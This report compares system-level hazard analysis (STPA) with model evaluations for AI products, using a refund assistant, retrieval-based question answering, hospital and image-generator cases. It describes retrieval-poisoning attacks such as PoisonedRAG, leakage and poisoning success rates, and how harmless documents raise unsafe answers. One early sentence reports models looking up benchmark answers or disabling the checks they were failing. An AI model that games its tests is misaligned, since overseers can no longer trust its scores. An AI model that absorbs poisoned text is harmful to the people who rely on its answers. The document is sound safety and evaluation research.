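# Hazards that system-level analyses of AI deployments found and model evaluations missed

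## What a system-level hazard analysis examines and a model evaluation does not

A large language model is a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it. Most people use such a model through a product, to which a company has added written instructions, a store of documents, tools that can send messages or move money, and staff who monitor the result. One way to check whether the product is safe is a model evaluation, which tests the model's outputs or abilities on chosen inputs, apart from the product. Another is a system-level hazard analysis, a structured study of the whole system in which analysts ask how the model, software, people and organisations could together cause harm even if each of them works as specified.

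Engineers have analysed hazards in aircraft and chemical plants for decades, but the use of system-level methods on AI is newer. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that researchers have only recently started to apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the field's central method, to the most advanced AI systems.

### What an evaluation holds fixed

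*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model". Its guidance covers automated evaluations, in which a program, often another language model, grades the answers. The evaluator chooses the test items and the wording of the prompts, and sets the temperature (how random the choice of each word is) and the reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it answers). The records should show which provider served the model and whether its safeguards were on. The evaluator then runs each item several times to produce a score.

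Evaluators have good reasons to fix so many test conditions. Comparing two models' scores is of little use unless the same graders scored both by the same criteria. The network also advises evaluators to switch off internet access where a test does not need it, because models have looked up benchmark answers online or disabled the checks they were failing. Switching it off helps keep the scores valid, but it also cuts the model off from connections that a product may depend on. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and responses without the interface or the people of a real deployment.

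Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the problem as a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system, and M is the trained model. S is the scaffolding around the model, meaning its instructions, memory, document search, interface and tools. C is the context, which covers who the users are, what they are doing and who oversees them. In the paper's hypothetical example, two clinical assistants run an identical model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other has the model ask for the patient's history, current medication and allergies, and gives no recommendation until it has them. The assistants behave differently even though the model is the same, so no test of the model alone can tell them apart.

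That argument is purely logical and holds for any product in which S or C can vary. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested the effect of scaffolding in 180 transcripts from three models. A prompt that instructed the model to help users check its answers raised one model to the top of the scale and left another unchanged. The effect therefore depended on the model, and nobody could have predicted it from the scaffolding alone either. They also audited 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items, and found none that scored whether an answer helps the user verify it. They chose these benchmarks for relevance to their argument, so the audit is evidence about influential alignment tests, not about all testing.

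Evaluators know about most of these limits. The network asks them to approximate real use as far as is practical, and treats tests of agents (models that act through tools), attacks on safeguards and studies of human users as separate work outside its guidance. In a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST acknowledges that automated benchmark evaluations cannot meet every objective. It is also not obvious that evaluators should let everything vary. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes that a test of the bare model becomes less informative as products acquire tools, but that a memory test with web search switched on measures search instead of memory.

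People err when they treat a model's score as an assessment of the whole product. Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of attributing an outcome to the model when the staff's workflow or incentives produced it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) traces this confusion to the lack of any systematic description of the setting.

### STAMP: losses without a failed part

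Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the accident model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and it largely determines what an analyst looks for. Leveson observes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about causes that are now incomplete. A fault tree, for instance, traces a loss back through combinations of failed components.

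Such tools take a system apart, study the pieces and combine the results. According to the STPA handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), this works only if the components operate independently, with no feedback loops or other indirect effects among them, and their interactions can be examined two at a time. Each component must also behave the same when examined alone as it does within the system. Anyone who judges a product by its model's test score assumes that this last condition holds.

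In STAMP, a system is safe as long as its controllers, which can be people, teams or programs, keep it within certain limits. A loss means that control was inadequate. Broken parts are one of several causes of inadequate control.

The standard example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs signalled a landing. The legs vibrated when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers expected, and the sensors correctly registered the vibration. The software received this as a landing signal and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the speed at impact as 80 km/h and stresses that no single component failed.

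The software was faulty in the sense that it lacked a requirement to ignore false signals of this kind. But the programmers had met the requirements they were given, and the software would have passed a test against them. The claim that a loss can occur even when every part meets its specification depends on defining "failure" narrowly, as a departure from the specification, and the specification itself may be wrong.

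Leveson and Thomas also describe an incident on car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every parked car does on a ferry. The disabled cars could not drive ashore and blocked the ferry system until enough tow trucks arrived. No one was responsible for noticing the problem in advance because the cars and ferries had not been designed as one system.

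Cases like these show that losses can occur without a failed part, but a few accidents chosen as examples cannot show how often this happens. Writers on AI have nonetheless adopted the stronger claim that it is usual. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a study of AI tools for hazard analysis, says that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control among parts that work "as designed".

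### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and her colleagues built STPA on STAMP as a method for finding hazards before an accident. The handbook's main example is an airliner's braking system.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first list the losses, which are outcomes that the people affected find unacceptable, such as injury, damage, leaked data or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under unfavourable outside conditions. At a nuclear plant, for example, the escape of radioactive material is a hazard because the operators can control it, whereas the wind is an outside condition they can't control. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list only about seven to ten hazards, to describe the whole system rather than a part, and to avoid the word "unsafe" because it doesn't specify what the hazard is.

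Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint. "Aircraft come too close to each other" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance". A second constraint covers violations of the first. If aircraft do come too close, something must detect it and prevent a collision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* gives a similar pair of constraints for AI. The first is that safeguards must always match the capabilities of the deployed model. The second is that if the model outgrows them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

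**Control structure.** The second step is to draw a diagram with controllers above the things they control. Arrows pointing down represent control actions, which are the controller's instructions or decisions, and arrows pointing up represent feedback. Each controller acts on its internal picture of the state of what it controls. An arrow means only that a channel exists, not that anyone obeys the instruction or that the feedback is accurate. Drawing the diagram sometimes exposes a flaw straight away, such as a controller that lacks the information it needs or a report that goes to somebody with no power to act on it.

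The analysts then look for unsafe control actions by taking the control action each downward arrow represents and finding the contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. A control action can lead to a hazard in four ways, and Leveson and Thomas assert that this list is provably complete.

| How the control action is unsafe | Automatic brakes on an airliner |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No braking after touchdown, although the crew has armed the system |
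| The controller gives it and should not, or gives it in the wrong amount | Braking during a normal take-off; too little braking after landing |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Whether an action is safe depends on its context. Braking, for example, cannot be judged safe or unsafe without knowing whether the aircraft is landing or taking off. STPA is a worst-case analysis, so an unsafe action stays in the table even if there is a backup. The method therefore does not estimate how likely any event is.

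**Loss scenarios.** The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could occur, and how a correct command could be carried out wrongly or not at all. Suppose an aircraft's automatic brakes do not engage on landing. This could happen without any broken part if the wheels are skimming over a wet runway and turning too slowly for the brake controller to detect the landing. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a stricter procedure, in which the analyst first assumes that the controller had correct information and decided wrongly, and then that the information was wrong. He reports that this procedure often finds previously unknown flaws, but has more rules and takes longer to teach.

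All of this is reasoning about a design, and its quality depends on what the analysts know. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes a small trial for an AI company, in which one or two people take a single threat and question the staff who understand the system and its deployment. Leveson, who invented STPA, states in the handbook that in every comparison it found everything the older methods found, and more. Those comparisons were with fault trees and similar techniques, so they don't show how STPA compares with model evaluations.

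CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is one of two related methods that appear alongside STPA. It starts from a loss that has already happened. Investigators use it to work out which controls were inadequate and why, while STPA analysts ask the same questions about a design.

STPA-Sec extends STPA to losses that attackers cause. It keeps the diagram and the four kinds of unsafe control action, but in the last step the analyst also considers how an attacker could forge, alter, block or intercept each command and each piece of feedback.

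### Four classes of hazard

Of the many ways hazards can arise in AI products, four matter most for a comparison with model evaluations. All four appear in the STPA handbook's lists of causes, though the grouping is not part of STPA.

Missing feedback means that information about how a system behaves in use reaches the developer (the organisation that trained the model) too late or not at all. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at an Austrian university whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots kept braking, longer and harder, and stronger pedals would not have fixed the missing feedback.

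A misconfiguration is a setting, permission or connection that makes the system unsafe even though the model itself hasn't changed. It is chosen by the operator, the organisation that sets up and runs the model in a product or a test. The operator may also be the model's developer.

An interface hazard arises where two parts exchange data or commands. A message can be lost or late, or the receiver can misinterpret a message that arrives intact. In the braking example, the wheel sensors may briefly report zero speed while the anti-skid function is working, and the brake controller may then treat the aircraft as stationary.

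An interaction hazard comes from parts that each behave acceptably when tested alone, as with the lander and the ferries. Some hazards fit more than one class. For example, a wrong default in a shared data field is both a bad setting and an interface fault, and it matters little which label an analyst gives it.

### An invented example: the refund assistant

In this invented example, a shop runs a support assistant on a language model. A policy team writes the refund rules, and every 7 days a program copies them into a document index, a searchable store that the assistant retrieves text from. When a customer asks for a refund, the assistant looks up the rule, decides whether to approve the request, and if so, instructs a payment tool to send the money. The tool pays 200 refunds a day.

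The possible losses are that the shop pays money it does not owe, or that a customer does not receive money the shop owes. The hazard is that the shop decides refunds under a rule that is no longer in force. In the control structure, the policy team directs the assistant through the rules, and the assistant directs the payment tool through its orders. The policy team gets no feedback about which version of the rules the index holds. Two of the assistant's unsafe control actions are ordering a refund that the current rule forbids and failing to order one that it allows.

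For the loss scenario, let the policy team change a rule *t* days after a refresh. Until the next refresh, the number of refunds that follow the old rule is

200 × (7 − *t*)

If the rule changes just after a refresh, *t* is close to zero and 1,400 refunds follow the old rule. If the change is equally likely to come at any moment of the week, an average of 700 refunds do. Only the refunds that the two rules treat differently are wrong, but nobody at the shop knows which those are.

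This is an interaction hazard. The index refreshes on schedule, the assistant reads its documents correctly, and the tool pays the amount the assistant specifies. If an evaluator gives the model a rule and a customer's request, then checks the decision against that rule, the evaluator will correctly record a pass. The evaluator supplies the rule and the expected answer together, so the rule cannot be out of date in the test.

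A test of the complete product could expose the delay if someone thought to change a rule between two refreshes and count what followed. Leveson and Thomas list creating test cases as one use of loss scenarios, and this scenario would yield such a test directly. There is dispute over whether published evaluations missed hazards of this kind or were never designed to find them. The scenario would also suggest two repairs: a daily refresh, which caps the number at 200, and a refresh whenever the policy team saves a change, which brings it close to zero.

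A misconfiguration can occur even when the rules stay the same. Suppose the shop wants a person to approve any refund above 100, but an employee enters 1,000 as the limit in the payment tool. Refunds of 640 now go out without human approval, and the most the tool can pay in a day without that approval rises from 20,000 to 200,000. Because the limit is set in the payment tool, a test of the model would give the same result with either number.

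An interface hazard arises, for example, when an assistant correctly orders a refund of 80 Danish kroner, but the tool reads only the number and pays 80 euros, which is several times too much. An evaluator who reads the assistant's output would find no error, and neither would an engineer who tests the tool with orders in euros.

As an example of missing feedback, suppose the model itself sometimes misapplies an exception for gifts and refuses people who are entitled to their money. Customers' complaints reach only the payments team, which corrects each case by hand and closes it. That team has no authority over the assistant and no contact with the developer, so neither the policy team nor the developer learns of the errors. The stale index corrected itself after 7 days, but these refusals continue. The developer's next evaluation misses them too, because it reuses the old test items, none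 of which involves a gift.

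## Question answering over documents

The refund assistant is invented, but analysts have published hazard studies of systems with the same design, in which a language model answers questions from a store of documents. One study is by David Schulker of the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) takes military planning as its case. Commanders and their staffs issue directives as planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages each. Planners might save time by asking a program questions instead of searching the orders themselves.

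### From a question to a planning decision

Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before anyone asks a question, software splits the orders into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers). Passages with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions.

When a planner types a question, a remote interface carries it to the system, and the embedding model turns it into a vector as well. The retrieval component then looks for the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

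similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is a passage's vector. Multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results gives q · d, and |q| and |d| are the vectors' lengths. A value near 1 means that the vectors point in almost the same direction. The retrieval component passes only the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five, to the language model along with the question, so the rest of the order never reaches the model. The model writes an answer, and the interface returns it to the planner, who reads it and decides.

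Schulker defines the loss as a planning decision based on wrong information, and the hazard as the system returning a wrong answer. He traces the hazard to the embedding model, the retrieval step and the language model's response. He suggests three constraints, which are curating the data, automating tests and setting an interval for retraining.

### Seventeen unsafe control actions

Schulker lists 17 unsafe control actions (UCAs), numbered from the embedding model to the human reader. They fall into four groups according to where they arise.

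| Where the action arises | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|
| Embedding model (3) | Gives an incorrect vector (UCA 1); gives it too late (2); gives none (3) |
| Retrieval (4) | Misses relevant records that exist (4); returns irrelevant ones (5); returns records too late (6); returns none (7) |
| Language model (4) | Gives a non-factual response (8); responds too late (9); does not respond (10); shares information it should not (11) |
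| Interfaces, access and human use (6) | Interface does not pass on the question (12); system admits unauthorised people (13); system responds too late (14); system does not pass the answer to the interface (15); nobody oversees the output (16); answers are hard to use (17) |

An action from each group can end in the same loss. In a hypothetical case, a planner asks when a convoy must be clear of a bridge. The main text of the order gives 06:00, but an annex brings the time forward to 04:00.

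The annex may refer to the bridge by an abbreviation that the embedding model handles badly. The annex's vector then lies far from the question's (UCA 1), the search does not return the annex, and the language model gives 06:00 from the main text. Or the vector is good, but the retrieval component passes on only five passages and the annex ranks sixth (UCA 4). Or the language model receives both passages and still gives 06:00 (UCA 8). In each case, the planner could catch the mistake by opening the order but does not (UCA 16), and the convoy is still on the bridge two hours after it should have left.

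An evaluator who gives the language model the question and both passages would find the fault only in the third version, because in the other two the model's answer matches the passages it was given.

Model evaluations can catch some of the 17 UCAs. Tests of factual accuracy cover UCA 8, a non-factual response, and an evaluator can easily time a slow model. The list also follows the STPA handbook only loosely. Most entries describe a component's output rather than an instruction to something it controls, and few state the context that makes the action unsafe. No entry concerns duration, such as an answer that breaks off halfway. Each entry describes one part doing something wrong, so hazards that arise when every part behaves acceptably would have to be identified later, when analysts work out the loss scenarios.

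The list also starts when someone asks a question, and it omits the people who write the orders, load them into the store or withdraw old ones. An earlier analysis by the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation for space programmes, covered more of the system. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, studied a system that searches managers' weekly reports for risks. One language-processing model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone. Another compares them across customers, and staff review any that are at least 65% similar.

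One hazard in that analysis is that managers leave bad news out of their reports. The two models, however good, cannot flag a risk that nobody wrote down, and testing them on existing reports cannot reveal the omission. Crombie and Byrne recommended giving managers guidance and sending the office in charge a count of negative items and their sources as feedback. They drew 13 control structures and attributed 25 loss scenarios to inadequate feedback. Both analyses applied the same method to systems that read documents, so the difference is how much of the organisation each analyst included in the diagram.

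### Setting the actions against published metrics

Schulker next asked which available metrics would help a developer control these actions. Many metrics existed by January 2024, and he names HELM and BIG-bench, two large public collections of language-model tests. He compared each of his 17 actions with each class of metrics and marked whether the class was relevant to the action.

He concluded that some classes of metrics had no bearing on the losses the planners needed to prevent, so a developer could score well on them without making the system safer for its purpose. He also concluded that the research literature on language models offered no help in measuring cyber and information-security risks. Going by their wording, at least two of the actions involve these risks, namely the model sharing information it should not (UCA 11) and the system admitting unauthorised people (UCA 13). Either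 could expose a planning order to people who should not see it, even if every answer were correct.

This finding is about what people could measure. Schulker reports no test of a working system, and no case in which evaluators approved a system and the hazard appeared afterwards. His claim about the literature was also slightly too broad, since researchers had already described attacks through planted documents in 2023. Those papers showed that an attack could work, but they did not provide a standard measure that a developer could apply to a new system.

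These risks can also be found without STPA. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) applies conventional threat modelling to a generic RAG system, using two public catalogues of attacks, and identifies leaks of sensitive information and poisoned documents as significant risks. Schulker's contribution was to trace a component's behaviour to a loss, and then to a metric or the lack of one. The institute has since turned to deliberate attacks. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) combine STPA-Sec with wargaming in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*.

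### What security benchmarks measure in 2025 and 2026

The gap has narrowed since. *aiXamine* (2026) describes a general move from benchmarks of ability towards frameworks for safety, security and trustworthiness. For RAG systems, researchers now have measures of both leaks and planted text. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines them as simple proportions:

leakage success rate = queries that extract private knowledge / all leakage queries

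poisoning success rate = queries that produce the attacker's result / all poisoning queries

The leakage rate is directly relevant to UCA 11. The poisoning rate covers cases in which an attacker causes the irrelevant records of UCA 5 or the false answer of UCA 8. In an attack called PoisonedRAG, the attacker adds five passages to the store for each question. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from one standard set.

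Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 works on the security of RAG, 15 of them mainly about evaluation. Most of these measure integrity, meaning whether hostile or misleading text corrupts the answer. Few separately examine availability, the system's ability to keep answering legitimate questions. Studies of confidentiality have multiplied, but their measures of leakage can't be compared. For example, one study reports the share of personal details recovered, while another reports how accurately an attacker can guess whether a document is in the store.

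Almost all of the 15 also fix their questions in advance. An enemy who wanted to mislead military planners would not know what the planners would ask, so they would try to shift every answer about a certain river crossing or supply route. Xu and colleagues found only one evaluation study centred on such broader aims, and it concerns extracting documents. They used a language model for much of the screening and advise readers to treat their counts as patterns, not exact measurements.

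Audits of attack benchmarks for language models in general have found similar gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks into 24 combinations of target and technique, and reports that six public benchmarks leave at least 18 of them without a standard test. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) examines ten agent benchmarks, none of which tests attacks that carry over between sessions or develop slowly. An attack that uses a document planted in a document store can do both. According to *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026), frameworks that focus on hostile prompts leave out weaknesses in embeddings, uncontrolled use of computing resources and faults in the supply chain.

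Schulker's finding no longer holds as he stated it, because anyone can now measure how readily a RAG system leaks or absorbs planted text, at least for known attacks on a test collection. But the public rankings buyers are likely to consult still mostly concern invented facts and accuracy, as *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes. Benchmarks that come with their own documents and users also can't assess UCA 13 for a given product. Whether the product admits the wrong people depends on the accounts and permissions its operator has set up, and such a benchmark does not test those settings.

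### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

Most of this work assumes that somebody has tampered with the documents, but retrieval can also change a model's behaviour when nobody has. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. Another model judged whether each answer was safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the passages and 9.2% with them. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given the passages.

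The obvious explanation is that some articles contain dangerous information. An and colleagues checked the retrieved passages and found harmful answers in only 5.3% of the sets. When the set was harmless, Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time, against 31.5% when it was not. Weighting the two rates by how often each kind of set occurred gives the overall figure:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

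A harmful set of documents is about four times as likely as a harmless one to lead to an unsafe answer, but harmful sets are so rare that harmless ones account for about 82% of the unsafe answers.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Some answers put harmless material to harmful use. For example, a model used a passage on how police track vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. Others added dangerous knowledge from the model's own training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that safety training does not cover summarising sources and so is less effective when a model does this.

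This is a fairly clear example of an interaction hazard, because the model and the documents each pass their own safety test but fail in combination. None of Schulker's 17 actions describes it. UCA 11 comes closest but covers only the result. The researchers found the hazard by adding documents to an ordinary safety test, not through a hazard analysis, so evaluators can catch it as long as they test the model with its documents.

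Later work only partly supports the result. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. They supplied the documents directly, so retrieval quality did not affect the results.

All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the documents included the answer. The documents came from Wikipedia, not from an attacker, so this matters for ordinary products. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 15.9% of the harmful questions correctly without documents and 82.9% when the documents contained the answer. Documents that were only on the same topic had much less effect. Three models gave unsafe answers at roughly their original rate or below it, and one rose slightly. Only Qwen clearly became less safe,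 an effect An and colleagues had reported for most of their models. Random documents made every model safer, in part because the models replied that the documents did not contain the information. Extra text alone is therefore not enough to weaken a model's safeguards.

Testing a model alone is still of some use in judging its safety with documents. An and colleagues found that the safety ranking of models stayed mostly the same once documents were added. In the later study, the two safest models kept their places, but Qwen fell from third safest to least safe when it had relevant documents. Model evaluations can also overstate a hazard. When An and colleagues took hostile prompts that had broken through a model's safeguards without documents and used them on the same model with documents, the prompts failed.

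It is uncertain how far these findings apply to current products. The later study ran each test once, its three automated judges often disagreed, and it left out the filters that an operator would normally add. An and colleagues did include two large commercial models from 2024. Adding harmless documents raised the rate of unsafe answers from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o, but only from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

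### Six hazard scenarios and their tests

Testers need to turn such hazards into a plan that fits their budget. Elena Charnetzki and Carol Pomales of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, worked on this for the Defense Department's testing office. Their 2025 paper, *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, describes three difficulties. Even specialists found it slow and hard to list hazards from scratch, long lists overwhelmed programme managers and users, and existing catalogues of AI risks seldom defined a hazard in a way that led to a test, particularly for testers with little access to the model.

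They cite Schulker's slides for the method and took their hazards from published sources, including a study of real incidents and the profile of generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They arranged the hazards along a chain of events: a person enters a query, the system generates an output, the person acts on it, and harm may follow. Misuse occurs at the query stage, while bad content and poor quality arise in the output. Before the person acts, there is still a chance to notice the problem, correct it, or trust the output less. They derived six critical hazard scenarios from this model as templates for each programme to adapt.

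In an invented example of the adaptation, an analyst asks a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system about competitors' activities, as a stand-in for military intelligence. AI specialists rate how prevalent each hazard is likely to be, and users rate how badly it would affect their work. Both groups work from set questions, such as how users will judge whether an answer is good enough. Tests can then be run at four levels: the model alone, a component such as retrieval, the whole RAG capability, and the system with its users and safeguards.

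| Critical hazard scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact | Levels with a proposed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | High | Moderate | System, capability, model |
| User engages in unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | System, capability |
| Harmless prompt produces unacceptable content | Low | Low | Capability, model |
| Poor output goes undetected | High | High | System, capability, component, model |
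| User cannot correct poor output | Low | High | System |
| User relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | System |

The scenario of undetected poor output, the only one with two high ratings, shows how testers can turn a hazard into a set of tests. Benchmarks of the language model measure how often it invents facts. At the component level, context recall measures how much of the relevant material the retrieval component found, and context precision measures how much of the material it returned was relevant. These two measures correspond to Schulker's UCA 4 and UCA 5. Faithfulness measures whether the answer keeps to the retrieved passages. Testers also check whether the whole capability's answers are correct and relevant. Finally, they watch users at work to see whether anyone notices a bad answer, which is Schulker's UCA 16.

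Charnetzki and Pomales propose model-level tests for three of the six scenarios, but a model evaluation would reveal only part of each. For malicious use, it can show how readily the model complies with a harmful request, but not whether access controls and filters would have stopped it. For unacceptable content after a harmless prompt, it can show how the model behaves without the organisation's documents, but the experiments with Wikipedia suggest that this is an unreliable guide to how it behaves with them. For undetected poor output, it can reveal the poor output but not the failure to detect it.

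The other three depend on what people do and what the product lets them do. Testing the model alone cannot show whether users can override a wrong answer. Reliance is a partial exception. Charnetzki and Pomales list excessive certainty among the faults of an output, and an evaluator could measure that in the model alone, but not its effect on users.

All of this is a plan. The case is fictional, the ratings are the authors' judgement, and they report no results showing whether system tests catch more than model tests do. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) argue in companion slides, *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, that testing should be a process that starts early in a system's life, not a single event. This makes sense for RAG, because someone who adds an order to the document store can change the system's answers without touching the model.

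A small calculation with invented numbers shows how little the model's own score may settle. Let r be the chance that retrieval supplies the right passage, m the chance that the model answers correctly when it has that passage, and d the chance that the reader catches a wrong answer. If the answer is always wrong without the passage, the share of questions that end in an undetected wrong answer is

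(1 − r × m) × (1 − d)

With r = 0.90, m = 0.95 and d = 0.50, the share is 7.25%. A model evaluation measures only m. Raising m to 1 lowers the share to 5%. If readers instead caught 90% of the errors (d = 0.90), the share would fall to 1.45%.

The three numbers may also affect one another. Suppose a better model raises m to 0.99, and readers, who now meet fewer mistakes, check less carefully and catch only 30% of the wrong answers. The share rises to about 7.6%, so slightly more of the planners' decisions would rest on wrong information even though the model would score higher in its evaluation.

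## Missing feedback in an image generator and a hospital risk score

A planner who catches a wrong answer can correct their own decision, but the system's developers learn nothing from the mistake unless someone tells them. This kind of missing feedback is central to two published analyses. One examines an image generator without starting from a particular accident. The other works backwards from a loss connected with a risk score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

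The image generator turns a written description into pictures, and the risk score predicts what a patient's care will cost. Neither is a language-model product, but both are relevant to such products because people organise all three in similar ways. An image generator, like many chatbots, combines a model with filters on its inputs and outputs, and different teams are responsible for the parts. The hospitals relied on a model that someone else had trained and whose workings they did not understand, as do many companies that build on a language model. The feedback was missing from these arrangements between people, so changing the type of model would not fix the problem.

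### The image generator's filters and teams

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety. They developed it on three cases: a system in the Netherlands that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump under development in Canada, and image generators that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

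For the image generator, the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. An earlier paper, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), reports the same numbers and the same six losses, so the two papers probably share their fieldwork and should count as one body of evidence. According to the earlier paper, the eight were researchers, engineers and managers who had worked on image generators, and the 15 were artists from six countries who used them.

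The six losses are of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. STPA allows losses other than injury, but choosing these six makes the results harder to judge than if the loss were an aircraft crash, because people disagree about when a set of pictures is not diverse enough.

The control structure has three automated parts. When an artist types a description, an input filter checks the text and may block it. If the text passes, the model generates the images, and an output filter checks them before the artist sees them. Two teams direct these parts. The "responsible ML team", which decides what content is acceptable, designs the filters and sets their thresholds. The product team adjusts the model for this product and limits what it can draw.

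Another part of the structure covers the training data. A safety analyst gives requirements to a product manager, who passes them to the data scientists preparing the pictures and captions that the model will learn from.

The researchers assembled this structure from the interviews and from public documents, such as the description of the training data for an image model called Parti, rather than taking it from a single company. They filled gaps with assumptions, such as that the product has only two filters. A real company has the faults they found only if its teams work in roughly this way.

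### Three faults around the model

Developers of a model often use a dataset that another group collected and processed earlier. Rismani and colleagues found no feedback between the two groups in their image-generator case, and similar gaps between teams in their other cases. If the developers noticed that the model draws every surgeon as a man, they could adjust the model, but the group that chose the pictures would not hear about the problem and might supply the same pictures for the next model. The data scientists also do not report back on the dataset to the analyst who sets the safety requirements. The researchers suggest that someone may need to approve the data before anyone uses it.

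A badly chosen filter threshold is a simpler fault. A typical filter scores each image on how likely it is to be unsafe and blocks those above the threshold. In an invented example, a generator makes 10,000 images a day, of which 100 are unsafe. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter misses 40 of the unsafe images and wrongly blocks 50 safe ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses only 5 but blocks 1,500 safe ones. Both settings can cause a loss, since artists may receive harmful pictures at the higher threshold and no pictures at the lower one. The 2023 paper includes the case of a team that keeps the thresholds from an earlier product without asking whether they suit the new one.

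Like the wrong limit in the refund assistant's payment tool, this is a misconfiguration that a test of the model alone cannot detect. But a test of the assembled product would reveal the difference in an afternoon, so this finding is evidence only against evaluations that test just the model.

Developers may also receive the wrong safety requirements from other teams, or receive the right ones too late to meet them before launch. Rismani and colleagues trace one version of this problem to an analyst who has no time to review the dataset before the product is due. Testing the generator might later reveal the unsafe images that result, but it would not reveal that a deadline caused them, and by then the model would already have been trained on the data.

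The researchers checked their findings against published work and with people who knew the systems, but no company has confirmed that these faults occurred in its product. They also acknowledge that STPA reduces every relationship to instructions and feedback, so it poorly represents teams that decide something together or influence each other informally. STPA is of limited use for analyzing the model itself, because developers choose the data and the architecture but do not control, and sometimes do not understand, what the model learns from them.

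### The same generator under failure mode analysis

The 2023 paper offers a rare direct comparison, because its researchers also applied an older method to the same generator. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) divides a process into steps and asks how each step could go wrong. The analyst then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, for how often it is likely to occur and for how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the ratings:

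risk priority = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

Preparing the training data includes filtering out sensitive records. If nobody filters them, the risk priority is 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. If the filter removes only some of them because its threshold is wrong, the priority is 9 × 7 × 5 = 315. The partial failure ranks higher because it is more likely and harder to notice. The developers check before training that somebody has run the filter, but they would learn that it had missed something only from the model's later output. STPA gives no such ranking, which is a disadvantage for a team that cannot fix everything.

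Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to three stages of the generator's life, and spent about 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist's use of the generator | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are little help in judging which method is better. The researchers did not try to make every list complete, and the same person led all six analyses, so ideas from one could easily carry over to another. The content of the lists is more informative.

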